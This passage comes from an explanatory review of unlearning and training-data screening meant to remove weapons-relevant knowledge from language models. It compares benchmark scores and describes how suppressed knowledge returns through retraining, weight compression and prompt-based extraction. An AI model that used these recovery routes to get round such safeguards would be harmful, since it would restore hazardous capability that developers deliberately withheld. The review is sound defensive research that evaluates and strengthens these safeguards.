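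where *a* is how active a neuron is and *v* is its list of numbers. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break each *v* into features. If a neuron contains a strong enough component of the unwanted concept, PISCES replaces that component with a negative one and rebuilds the list. It leaves the other neurons alone, because every rebuilding introduces a small error and many small errors would damage the model.

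To choose features for PISCES, the researchers look at which words each feature makes more likely. For Greek culture, they kept a feature that promotes "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece". They rejected one that promotes "Greece" along with "Italians", "Americans" and "Egyptians", since removing it would also affect the model's knowledge of other countries. A person makes the final choice, which typically takes less than a minute. PISCES depends on interpretability more than the other methods do, because it requires knowing both what a feature means and which neurons write it.

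Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium, but not on WMDP. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about the erased concept fell to 7.7% of its original level, while accuracy on similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter, stayed at 87.6%. RMU did almost as well on this model, with 8.3% and 86.7%. PISCES had a clearer advantage on a smaller Gemma model, where it kept 84.1% of the original accuracy on similar subjects, compared with 77.2% for RMU and 53.9% for ELM.

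PISCES worked best on concepts with clear and specific features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland. It worked less well on uranium, which lacked such features and is the most relevant of these examples to weapons of mass destruction. Removing concepts that required many features tended to do more damage to general knowledge, so using more features was not an easy solution.

### The scores compared

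The table gives scores before and after each method. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of weights, and a dash means the paper's main comparison gives no score for neighbouring subjects. The table omits Farrell and colleagues' results because they used a different measure of accuracy.

| Method and tester | Model | WMDP biology | General knowledge | Neighbouring science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
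| RMU, Li and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | Large losses in virology and computer security |
| RMU, Li and colleagues | Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% | – |
| RMU, Ashuach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% → 34.5% | 61.2% → 59.5% | School and college biology 76.8% → 67.8% |
| Conditional clamping (refusal version), Khoriaty and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 58.6% → 27.2% | 57.1% → 53.5% (four subjects) | Not tested |
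| ELM, Gandikota and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 58.5% → 56.6% | Slight losses on closely related subjects |
| ELM, Gandikota and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 82.4% → 32.1% | 77.7% → 75.7% | – |
| ELM, Ashuach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% → 41.4% | 61.2% → 55.3% | School and college biology 76.8% → 62.2% |
| CRISP, Ashuach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% → 30.9% | 61.2% → 60.3% | School and college biology 76.8% → 74.1% |
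| CRISP, Ashuach and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 55.3% → 29.7% | 46.3% → 46.3% | School and college biology 55.3% → 54.5% |
| PISCES, Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Not tested; 7.7% of original accuracy on erased concepts | 99.4% of original score | 87.6% of original accuracy on similar subjects |

Most of the methods bring WMDP scores close to chance and lower general-knowledge scores by one to four points. With scores corrected for guessing, Llama 3 70B went from knowing about 77% of the WMDP biology answers to about 9%, and lost about 4% of what it knew on MMLU. On these benchmarks, the claim that developers can suppress dangerous knowledge with little other damage looks well supported.

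Scores for a rival's method may understate how well it works, since each team had more reason to get its own method working well. When Gandikota and colleagues ran RMU on Llama 3 8B, the model scored 49.4% on biology afterwards, and its MMLU score fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. Ashuach and colleagues got a much better result with RMU on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, but a worse result with ELM than its inventors had reported on the older model. The models differ slightly, and Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method, so their comparison is probably the fairest of these, although they invented CRISP, one of the methods compared.

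Combined scores can also mislead. Ashuach and colleagues average forgetting, retained biology, general knowledge and writing quality into one number, using a formula that penalises any very low score. CRISP scores highest of the three methods in all four of their tests. But the original Llama model, with nothing removed, scores 56.6 in the biology test, above RMU's 52.5 and not far below CRISP's 60.1. In the cyber test on Gemma, the original model scores 52.6 and CRISP 49.0. A developer worried about weapons would not consider an unmodified model a success, so the separate scores are more useful.

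### Damage to neighbouring science

An average over many subjects can hide serious damage to one of them. If a model's score on one of MMLU's 57 subjects fell from 50% to 25%, its equally weighted average across all of them would drop by less than half a percentage point. A model that shows only a small loss in general knowledge could therefore no longer be able to help a virology student.

The comparison on Llama 3.1 8B is the best evidence that interpretability reduces this damage. CRISP lowered the model's score on school and college biology by less than three points, while RMU lowered it by nine and ELM by almost fifteen. CRISP also suppressed more of the hazardous knowledge than either. On Gemma, RMU and ELM lowered the WMDP score slightly more than CRISP, but they again did much more damage to ordinary biology. Choosing specific features seems to separate virology from the rest of biology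 better than scrambling everything the model represents when it reads about viruses.

However, school and college biology are only fairly distantly related to the suppressed material. In RMU's original tests, Zephyr maintained its performance in college biology but not in introductory virology. CRISP treats expert virology as material to suppress, so it is likely to make a model less useful to people who work on vaccines or diagnose infections, and the published comparison does not measure how much less. ELM's inventors describe the losses on closely related subjects as slight for both ELM and RMU, whereas Li and colleagues say that RMU "greatly drops" performance in virology and computer security. The two teams may have looked at different subjects.

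Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU also miss damage to a model's writing that a student would notice at once. Ashuach and colleagues had their treated models write about ordinary topics such as genetics and infection, and used another model to rate the fluency from 0 to 2. The original Llama model scored 1.24, CRISP 0.77, RMU 0.56 and ELM 0.25. Given the start of a textbook sentence about viruses needing host cells, the CRISP version continued sensibly, but the RMU version broke down into repeated words and the ELM version wrote that it would not talk about that.

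The methods differ less on cybersecurity. On Llama 3.1 8B, all three lowered the WMDP cyber score from 41% to between 29% and 34%, and computer science scores hardly changed. The starting score was low, so there was less to suppress. These questions are also a poor measure of an agent's ability to attack a network, which depends largely on general programming skill.

### Small models and no chemistry

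The largest model in these experiments has 70 billion weights, and most have 8 billion or fewer. They are much smaller and much less capable than frontier models. The methods that use features have been tested on the narrowest range of models, Gemma and Llama models with no more than 8 billion weights. A company could train autoencoders for its own frontier model, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it would have to find far more features. ELM's results on models with 32 and 70 billion weights are encouraging, but ELM does not use features.

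None of these experiments removed knowledge of chemical weapons. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the first experiments, and the later studies tested only biology, cybersecurity or concepts unrelated to WMDP. The evidence that developers can suppress dangerous knowledge with little other damage therefore comes mostly from testing small models on biology questions. Even in those tests, the damage is greatest in the sciences closest to the hazardous subject.

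## Whether suppressed knowledge is gone

A model that scores close to chance on WMDP right after treatment to remove dangerous knowledge may score higher once people compress it, train it further or question it cleverly. When researchers have checked, they have usually recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

### What would count as removal

Suppose a model can give the opening years of twenty bridges, and after some treatment it gets them all wrong. The treatment may have removed the years from the model's weights, or it may only have stopped the model from stating them. The model's score is the same either way. To find out which happened, a tester could retrain the model on ten of the years and then ask about the other ten. Knowing when one bridge opened doesn't reveal when another did, so if the model now gets the other ten right, those years must still have been in its weights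 after the treatment.

A more exact definition compares the treated model, *U*, with a reference model, *R*, that never learned the subject. Let score(*M*, *i*) be the score of model *M* after some change *i*, such as compression or further training, where *i* = 0 means no change.

- **Suppression:** score(*U*, 0) ≈ score(*R*, 0), but score(*U*, *i*) > score(*R*, *i*) for at least one change *i*.
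- **Removal:** score(*U*, *i*) ≈ score(*R*, *i*) for every change *i*.

The reference model must go through the same change, because further training may itself teach the subject. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this a condition of a fair test. It adds that passing a test supports a claim only for the conditions and times tested. Repeated failures to recover the knowledge therefore cannot prove that it was removed, although one successful recovery proves that it was only suppressed.

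A very low score can be a sign that a model hasn't forgotten in the strict sense. *Position* points out that a model trained without certain data may still answer partly correctly from other things it knows, whereas a model that refuses every question scores zero. It classes WMDP as a test of suppression because the benchmark has no reference model, trained without the data in question, for comparison. Training one at frontier scale would usually cost too much, so researchers have to use a substitute.

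Removing dangerous knowledge protects against jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet. It may also be easier to test than jailbreak resistance, because retraining a model takes less ingenuity than inventing new ways to trick it.

One objection is that retraining could make a model seem to have kept knowledge it had really lost. If someone removed every fact about Harry Potter from a model, its remaining knowledge might let it infer many of those facts from a little text about the books. Even if this happens, a developer would still have to worry about misuse, because an attacker could restore the knowledge just as easily.

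### How much comes back

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this for PISCES, their method of editing the neurons that write a concept, and for several competing methods. They trained the treated models further on text about the erased concept, leaving out any passage that answered the test questions. The table gives accuracy on the erased concepts as a percentage of the original model's.

| Model | Method | After erasure | After further training |
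|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2% | 103.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3% | 51.5% |

RMU and ELM had mostly hidden the knowledge. PISCES did better, which suggests that edits last longer when the concept is located first, but Llama edited with PISCES still regained more than 60% of its lost accuracy. On Gemma, an older fact-editing method called MEMIT held up about as well as PISCES, at 52.1%. MEMIT had also cut the model's accuracy on similar subjects to 38%, so some of its durability may come from damage to the model. The concepts tested were subjects such as golf and Harry Potter, and the comparison didn't include a model that had never learned them.

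The pattern is similar for knowledge related to biological weapons. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that after NPO, a method that trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely, Zephyr 7B scored 26% on the WMDP biology test, close to the score expected from guessing. A small amount of further training raised its score to 63%, about the same as the untreated model's. That small amount of training is very unlikely to have taught the model the whole subject from scratch.

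Attackers can sometimes recover suppressed knowledge without access to the model's weights. Ren and colleagues cite a study that recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge this way, and another that found larger models more vulnerable to this kind of extraction. If that holds generally, tests on small models overstate how secure unlearning would be in a frontier model. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in preliminary tests that adversarial prompts had a negligible effect on the concepts they had erased, so resistance to users who can only send text seems to vary a lot.

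Ren and colleagues also suggest why methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it. Many of these methods run training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it. Researchers tried this on facts about invented authors, then compared the model's activations for authors it was meant to forget, authors it was meant to remember, and authors it had never seen. If the model had forgotten the first group, its activations for them should have resembled those for the authors it had never seen. Instead, they formed a separate cluster, far from the activations for the other two groups, which stayed close together.

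The model had evidently learned to recognise the authors it was meant to forget and to answer questions about them badly. It also failed ordinary questions when they were paired with a question about one of these authors. This works much like a filter, but it is built into the weights and gives no sign when it is active.

Some reports of recovery are less reliable than they look. According to work described by Ren and colleagues, a few extraction techniques are powerful enough to make a model produce text it never learned. Xu and colleagues therefore want testers to include material that the model cannot have known. This problem does not explain the results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who kept the answers out of the retraining text.

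### Compression can undo unlearning

Suppressed knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Developers and users often compress a model so that it runs faster and needs about a quarter of the memory. They round each weight to one of 16 values, which takes four bits to store instead of the usual 16.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Forgetting That Sticks* why rounding a model's weights can reverse unlearning. Most unlearning methods make tiny changes to billions of weights, and rounding can erase them, just as rounding to the nearest pound erases a price rise from £4.20 to £4.23. For Llama 3.1 8B, they calculate that a method which spreads its changes evenly and preserves other knowledge can move each weight by only about 0.000002. The smallest gap between two rounded values is about 0.00084, nearly 400 times as large, so most weights round to the same value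 as before.

Earlier research that Sadhu and colleagues cite found that up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge came back this way. Sadhu and colleagues' own tests mostly found smaller effects. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Before any treatment, the model scored 76.3% on WMDP biology and 60.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

| Method | WMDP biology, before compression | WMDP biology, after compression | MMLU |
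|---|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| LUNAR, which redirects activations | 62.1% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| MANSU, their own method | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Sadhu and colleagues write that forgotten knowledge returned after compression with every reverse-training method, by six or seven points. Their main results don't quite support this. The largest rise on this test was five points, in a model that had already lost nearly all its general knowledge, and the score after NPO fell slightly. The effect was clearer on cybersecurity questions with another model, Qwen 3 8B, where compression raised the score after a variant of NPO from 27.0% to 40.3%, reversing about half of the drop from unlearning. Compression can therefore undo a good deal of unlearning, but how much depends on the method, the model and the subject.

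### What MANSU achieved

MANSU is designed to make fewer and larger changes. It has three steps:

1. It traces which parts of the model contribute most to the unwanted answers and selects ten of them, which researchers call a circuit. The weights it finally changes are about 3.2% of the total.
2. It trains only that circuit to get the unwanted answers wrong, and skips the weights that matter most for knowledge worth keeping.
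3. It enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding.

The third step worked as intended. When Sadhu and colleagues compressed the MANSU model, its score on the unwanted material fell slightly in all eight main comparisons. But a score of 39.0% on WMDP biology is well above chance. After the usual correction for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 68% to about 19%. The method had much less effect on Qwen, whose share fell from about 74% to 44%.

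MANSU is also one of the few methods with published results for chemistry. With MANSU, Llama's chemistry score fell from 53.3% to 30.7% after compression, and its MMLU score fell by only two points. NPO reduced the chemistry score further, to 22.7%, but lowered the MMLU score by more than six points.

MANSU separated dangerous knowledge from general knowledge much better than it separated one part of a hazardous field from another. Llama's losses in general knowledge were small, but on WMDP questions that Sadhu and colleagues set aside as material the model was supposed to keep, its score fell from 76.3% to 52.3% in biology and from 53.3% to 39.8% in chemistry.

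Locating the knowledge also seems to have helped to remove it in these experiments, although earlier studies had given reasons to doubt that it would. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the circuit with a random one of the same size, the biology score fell only to 50.0% instead of 43.0%, and MMLU fell to 47.0% instead of 57.3%. This comparison used a single random choice. The main experiments tested whether the forgetting survives compression, but not whether it survives someone deliberately retraining the model.

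### Training against recovery

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to make unlearning irreversible. In hundreds of small experiments, they found that almost every method could make a model bad at predicting the unwanted text, but that further training usually restored the ability immediately.

MUDMAN is based on the suspicion that ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of a model that hold the knowledge without destroying them. Once those parts are inactive, the training program can no longer find them to erase. MUDMAN therefore trains a second copy of the model to be good at the unwanted subject, which should switch the parts back on. It uses this copy to work out how to change the main model's weights.

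Its most important feature is a rule about which changes to allow. For each weight, the method calculates one change that would harm the unwanted knowledge, *g*ᵤ, and another that would help the knowledge worth keeping, *g*ᵣ. It then applies

change = *g*ᵤ if *g*ᵤ and *g*ᵣ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

The unlearning method MUDMAN changes a weight only if the change that erases dangerous knowledge would also benefit general knowledge. If erasing a fact about viruses means raising a weight, for example, MUDMAN leaves the weight alone when general knowledge would benefit from lowering it. Many older methods also make changes that harm general knowledge, then try to repair the damage. MUDMAN also rescales its changes so that unlearning does not slow down towards the end.

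MUDMAN did 40% better than an earlier method, TAR, after retraining. Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on dangerous biology and on a harmless skill, writing Python code.

The result is an improvement over a weak starting point. The largest model had only about a billion weights and, without any unlearning, scored 43.5% on WMDP biology, which means it knew only about a quarter of the answers after allowing for guessing. Sondej and colleagues also removed the first step of TAR to simplify the comparison. They tuned each method against the same fixed course of retraining that they used to judge it, but an attacker could retrain differently. They limited the loss on MMLU to one percentage point but left out its questions on biology and health, where damage was most likely. They acknowledge that their tests do not settle whether MUDMAN removes abilities or only makes them harder to recover.

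*Model Immunization* reports a similar result for its hardened method on a larger model. Retraining brought NPO's score back to 63%, but the hardened version scored 36% after the same retraining. Corrected for guessing, those scores correspond to about 51% and 15% of the answers. Both results show that developers can make recovery harder, but not how well the model would resist an attacker with more time and material.

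### What a model can work out for itself

Even perfect removal of dangerous knowledge would not stop a model from working it out. Barez and colleagues argue that a model could rebuild a dangerous ability by combining harmless knowledge, such as general chemistry or basic programming. This is one of their main reasons for thinking that unlearning suits privacy better than safety. A model may be able to derive some dangerous science from general principles, but it can't derive a person's address that way.

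They do not measure how often this happens. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives an example from image generation. Researchers trained a model without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, and it could still draw him. But the training data included people's own photographs in which Mickey appeared, so the model had still been trained on images of him. This is better evidence that developers miss some of what they mean to remove than that models can reconstruct what is absent from their training data.

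In cybersecurity, models already work out facts they were never taught, such as undiscovered flaws in up-to-date programs. There is no comparable public evidence for biological or chemical weapons, where a model can't check its ideas by running a program. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas about such weapons, but reconstructing known science may be easier than inventing something new. The risk that models will reconstruct suppressed knowledge will probably grow as their reasoning improves.

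### What others can supply

A model can also use information in its prompt. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes how a user could mention a few facts about a person and get a model to infer something private, even after the developer removed that person's data. The evidence for this limit is stronger than the evidence for reconstruction, because researchers have shown that models trained without dangerous material can still use it when it appears in the prompt.

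Agents can also draw on web searches, stored documents and notes from earlier sessions. Xu and colleagues warn that evidence about a model alone is of little use for judging a system with these additions. In one experiment they describe, testers planted harmless marker phrases in an agent's memory and then deleted the original records. The agent's summaries still contained some of the phrases, and the testers could extract about a fifth of them. After the testers deleted the summaries too, they could extract none. An agent that had looked up something dangerous could keep it in the same way, however carefully its developer had suppressed that knowledge in the model's weights.

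How much protection remains depends on how easily people can find the missing information. If it is in a well-known paper, removing it from the model delays an attacker by a few minutes. If it is scattered across obscure sources, or if a novice would not know what to look for, the delay could be months.

### Suppression as one layer of defence

Defenders of suppression can accept all this and reply that a safeguard need not be permanent to be useful. Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough in many products, provided the model does not reveal the information when used as expected. *Position* agrees that this is often sufficient, except when the protection must survive later changes to the model.

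The reply is fairly strong when a company runs the model itself. Users cannot compress the model, and they can retrain it only if the company offers that service. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and a suppressed model gives useful help with one in five of those that get through. If the two safeguards fail independently, one dangerous request in 500 succeeds instead of one in 100. But if the disguises that get requests past the filter also get them past the suppression, the suppression adds little. A developer would have to test the two together to find out.

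Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in its own work. A separate filter must still contain enough knowledge of a dangerous subject to detect it, so removing that knowledge from the main model does not remove it from the whole system.

The reply is weaker for open-weight models. Recovery may take skill and effort, but only one person has to do it, and that person can publish the restored model. Suppression would still stop people who rely on the original version, and it might delay the first restored copy. That delay could be valuable if governments or vaccine makers used the time to prepare.

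No current method justifies certifying that dangerous knowledge is gone. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, finds that selective forgetting is possible but lists guaranteeing it as an unsolved problem. A developer could reasonably publish how much retraining its model withstood and how far the score rose after retraining and after compression. Anyone deciding whether to release the weights would then have an estimate of how much work it would take to recover the knowledge.

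## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during training

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training text. The model then has no such knowledge to locate or delete, and anyone who obtains the weights has to teach it the subject. A related approach lets the model read the material but confines what it learns to a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes afterwards. In tests, both approaches have withstood retraining better than unlearning has. But mistakes are harder to correct, because the developer must decide what counts as dangerous before an expensive training run begins.

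### Screening the training text

Probably the most thorough public test of screening comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied how much text about dangerous biology the models read. Their screening has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms typical of the research papers behind WMDP's biology questions. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training text.
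2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it judges too close to hazardous biology.

The classifier increased the computation used for training by less than 1%. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two of the terms, which removed about 8.4% of the main training text.

Much of the discarded text was probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that when the classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Fable's filters have a similar problem with false alarms, but a false alarm here removes one document from the training data instead of interrupting a user.

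The team trained the models only until they could reach 50% on the WMDP biology test. That score would normally suggest that a model knows about a third of the answers and guesses the rest, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Middling WMDP scores after unlearning are therefore hard to interpret, because a model could reach them with test-taking tricks alone.

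The team used two harder versions of the test. One is a multiple-choice version with 868 questions, which leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. On the version without options, the screened models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unscreened model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Screening caused no visible loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense, but this finding does not cover biology, where a loss was most likely.

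### Resistance to retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on biology papers closely related to the hazardous material. This came to about 305 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. Screening held up more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards, which usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the screened models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent and not just hidden. A screened model never read most of the hazardous material, so it comes close to the reference model in the strict definition of removal.

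Someone who already has suitable text could nevertheless reverse the screening with less than $100 of computing power, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining the text. Even the WMDP material was costly to assemble, and a collection about real weapons would require rarer expertise. The documents that a developer screens out could form part of such a collection, so the developer needs to guard them too. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution.

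O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on screening alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the screened models' scores on hazardous biology. The team suspects that even false papers familiarised the models with biological concepts and so helped them guess.

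### Information that users supply

Screening training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Models trained on screened data did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even when given the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

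O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little uplift in such cases, because a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. This is more convincing for an expert than for a novice, who may need the model to explain the document or apply it to a problem. Their test also used questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so it shows that screened models can find answers in a text, but not how well they reason about an unfamiliar science.

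A company that runs its own model could make use of this weakness by training one screened model and connecting it to a library of sensitive papers only when the user is a vetted scientist.

### Screening individual words

A mostly harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, so developers who filter whole documents must either lose the harmless text or let the model learn the dangerous part. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. During training, they hid medical tokens from the model and did not train it to predict them.

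The largest model in the study had 1.8 billion weights. After token screening, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document screening. The token-screened model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little of its biology knowledge. Both kinds of screening had a larger effect on larger models. This is encouraging for frontier models, although they are far larger than any model in the study.

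Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to recognise and refuse questions about a subject even when that subject has been screened out of its training data. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-screened model refused them about twice as often as an unscreened model did, and it still answered other questions. The document-screened model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, refusing a whole subject is easier than separating its safe and dangerous parts, and the screened models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

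Interpretability contributed to this result by helping to label the tokens. Rathi and Radford took about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma models, marked a sample of text according to which features it activated, and trained a small classifier on the sample. Such features may be good enough to help select training data for later models even when they are too incomplete to show everything a model has learned.

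*DETER* describes a method that combines screening with suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, the program takes one reverse step on some of the documents that screening removed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The experiments again used medical knowledge as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with about a billion weights trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of further training on medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unscreened model. With document screening alone it needed 0.10 million, and with screening followed by RMU it needed 0.15 million.

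Even after a twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on. Part of the quick recovery may come from the model adapting to the style of medical papers, so these figures do not show that it learned medicine from so little text. By the end of the retraining, the method no longer did better than token screening on medical questions.

### Choosing the location in advance

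Every form of screening depends on labels, and a missed document can teach the whole model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting the model learn from all the text while controlling where it stores certain subjects. In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to adjust the weight to improve the prediction. Gradient routing multiplies each gradient by a mask, *m*. In the simplest case,

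change in weight = −*r* × *m* × gradient,

where *r* sets the size of each step, and *m* is 1 if the current text may change that weight and 0 if it may not.

To remove knowledge of a subject, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers and direct what the model learns from text on that subject into those neurons. After training, they delete the extra neurons and briefly train the model on harmless text to repair any damage. They don't have to search for the knowledge, because they chose its location before training. They suggest that finding the right part of a network after training is very hard, which may be why models relearn a concept so quickly after researchers prune the neurons that seemed to hold it.

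One of their experiments shows why the method can work when some labels are missing. They directed what a model learned about the word "California" to a single position in its activations. Related words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that position, although they had applied no mask to those words. They call this effect absorption.

Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves some of the weights in every layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups.

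| Training text | Reserved weights while the model reads | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | Off | All the others |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | On | Any |

The developer switches off the reserved weights for some of the harmless text so that the model learns to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets these weights to zero.

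The method tolerates mislabelled text because the reserved weights begin to specialise early in training. When the model later reads an unlabelled passage on the unwanted subject, it already relies on those weights to predict the text, so training mostly updates them. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring the gradients from unlabelled text.

They also measured how much knowledge escaped into the rest of the model. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish while leaving 20% of it unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. It had actually read 144 million unlabelled ones, so

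leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

With screening, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model learns from every document the screening misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They then measured how much retraining on biology it took to bring the model back to the level of an ordinary one.

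| Method | Biology tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Screening out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also screening out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM matched the strictest screening without discarding text on neighbouring sciences, but it needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. Some of its apparent durability may be due to its slightly weaker general ability, since its recovery curve eventually resembled that of an equally weak screened model. Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM, like screening, won't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Their models were too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so they measured only how well the models predicted text.

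In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several removable modules with a method called GRAM. One of their models, with 800 million weights, had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching each module on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. A company could turn the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, or delete the modules before publishing the weights.

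GRAM removed knowledge about as well as screening when the labels were complete, and better when half of the text had no labels. In the second case, the GRAM model with its modules off predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the screened model matched one 85% of the way through. Neither result would be reassuring for weapons, because a model 60% of the way through training has already learned a good deal.

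The gap between the complete model and the model without its modules widened as the researchers increased the size from 50 million to 5 billion weights. However, Roland and colleagues caution that this gap is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. They tested recovery with only about half a million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and had not yet studied how later training as an assistant would affect the separation.

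### Models of DNA and proteins

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers usually publish the weights. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this worked, using a set of tests called BioRiskEval. It found that some of the excluded knowledge was easy to recover. Recovering knowledge of some viruses readily improved the model's knowledge of close relatives, but helped much less with distant ones. The paper also found that the released model's activations already held some information relevant to the excluded viruses.

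Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models with up to 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses but barely affected predictions about other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model, though the cost rose with size and might become an obstacle in much larger models.

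Screening is less effective for these models than for language models because most of the relevant sequences are public, whereas good text about weapons is scarce. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to some of the data or to the models themselves. Their models generally needed examples from a virus family to do well on it, so restricting those examples could help. However, the researchers measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

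### What developers have disclosed

Many developers screen their training data for safety in some way, but they publish few details. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned screening for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

One partial exception is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reduced the amount of biology-related data in their training, but did not do the same for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. The gpt-oss models' biology results were still in line with their general ability, though the reduction might have been expected to make them worse at biology than o4-mini.

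OpenAI reduced the data without removing all of it, so this is weak evidence about strict screening. It suggests that partial screening achieves little. Shilov and colleagues found the same in their Spanish experiment, where failing to screen out even a small share of the text greatly weakened the effect. OpenAI's researchers saw a possible benefit in this, because an attacker might also gain little by adding the missing biology back.

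Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) described earlier research in which it had removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Anthropic does not state there whether it screens the data used to train its Claude models. It had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists automated removal of personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to specific harms for future work.

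### The costs of prevention

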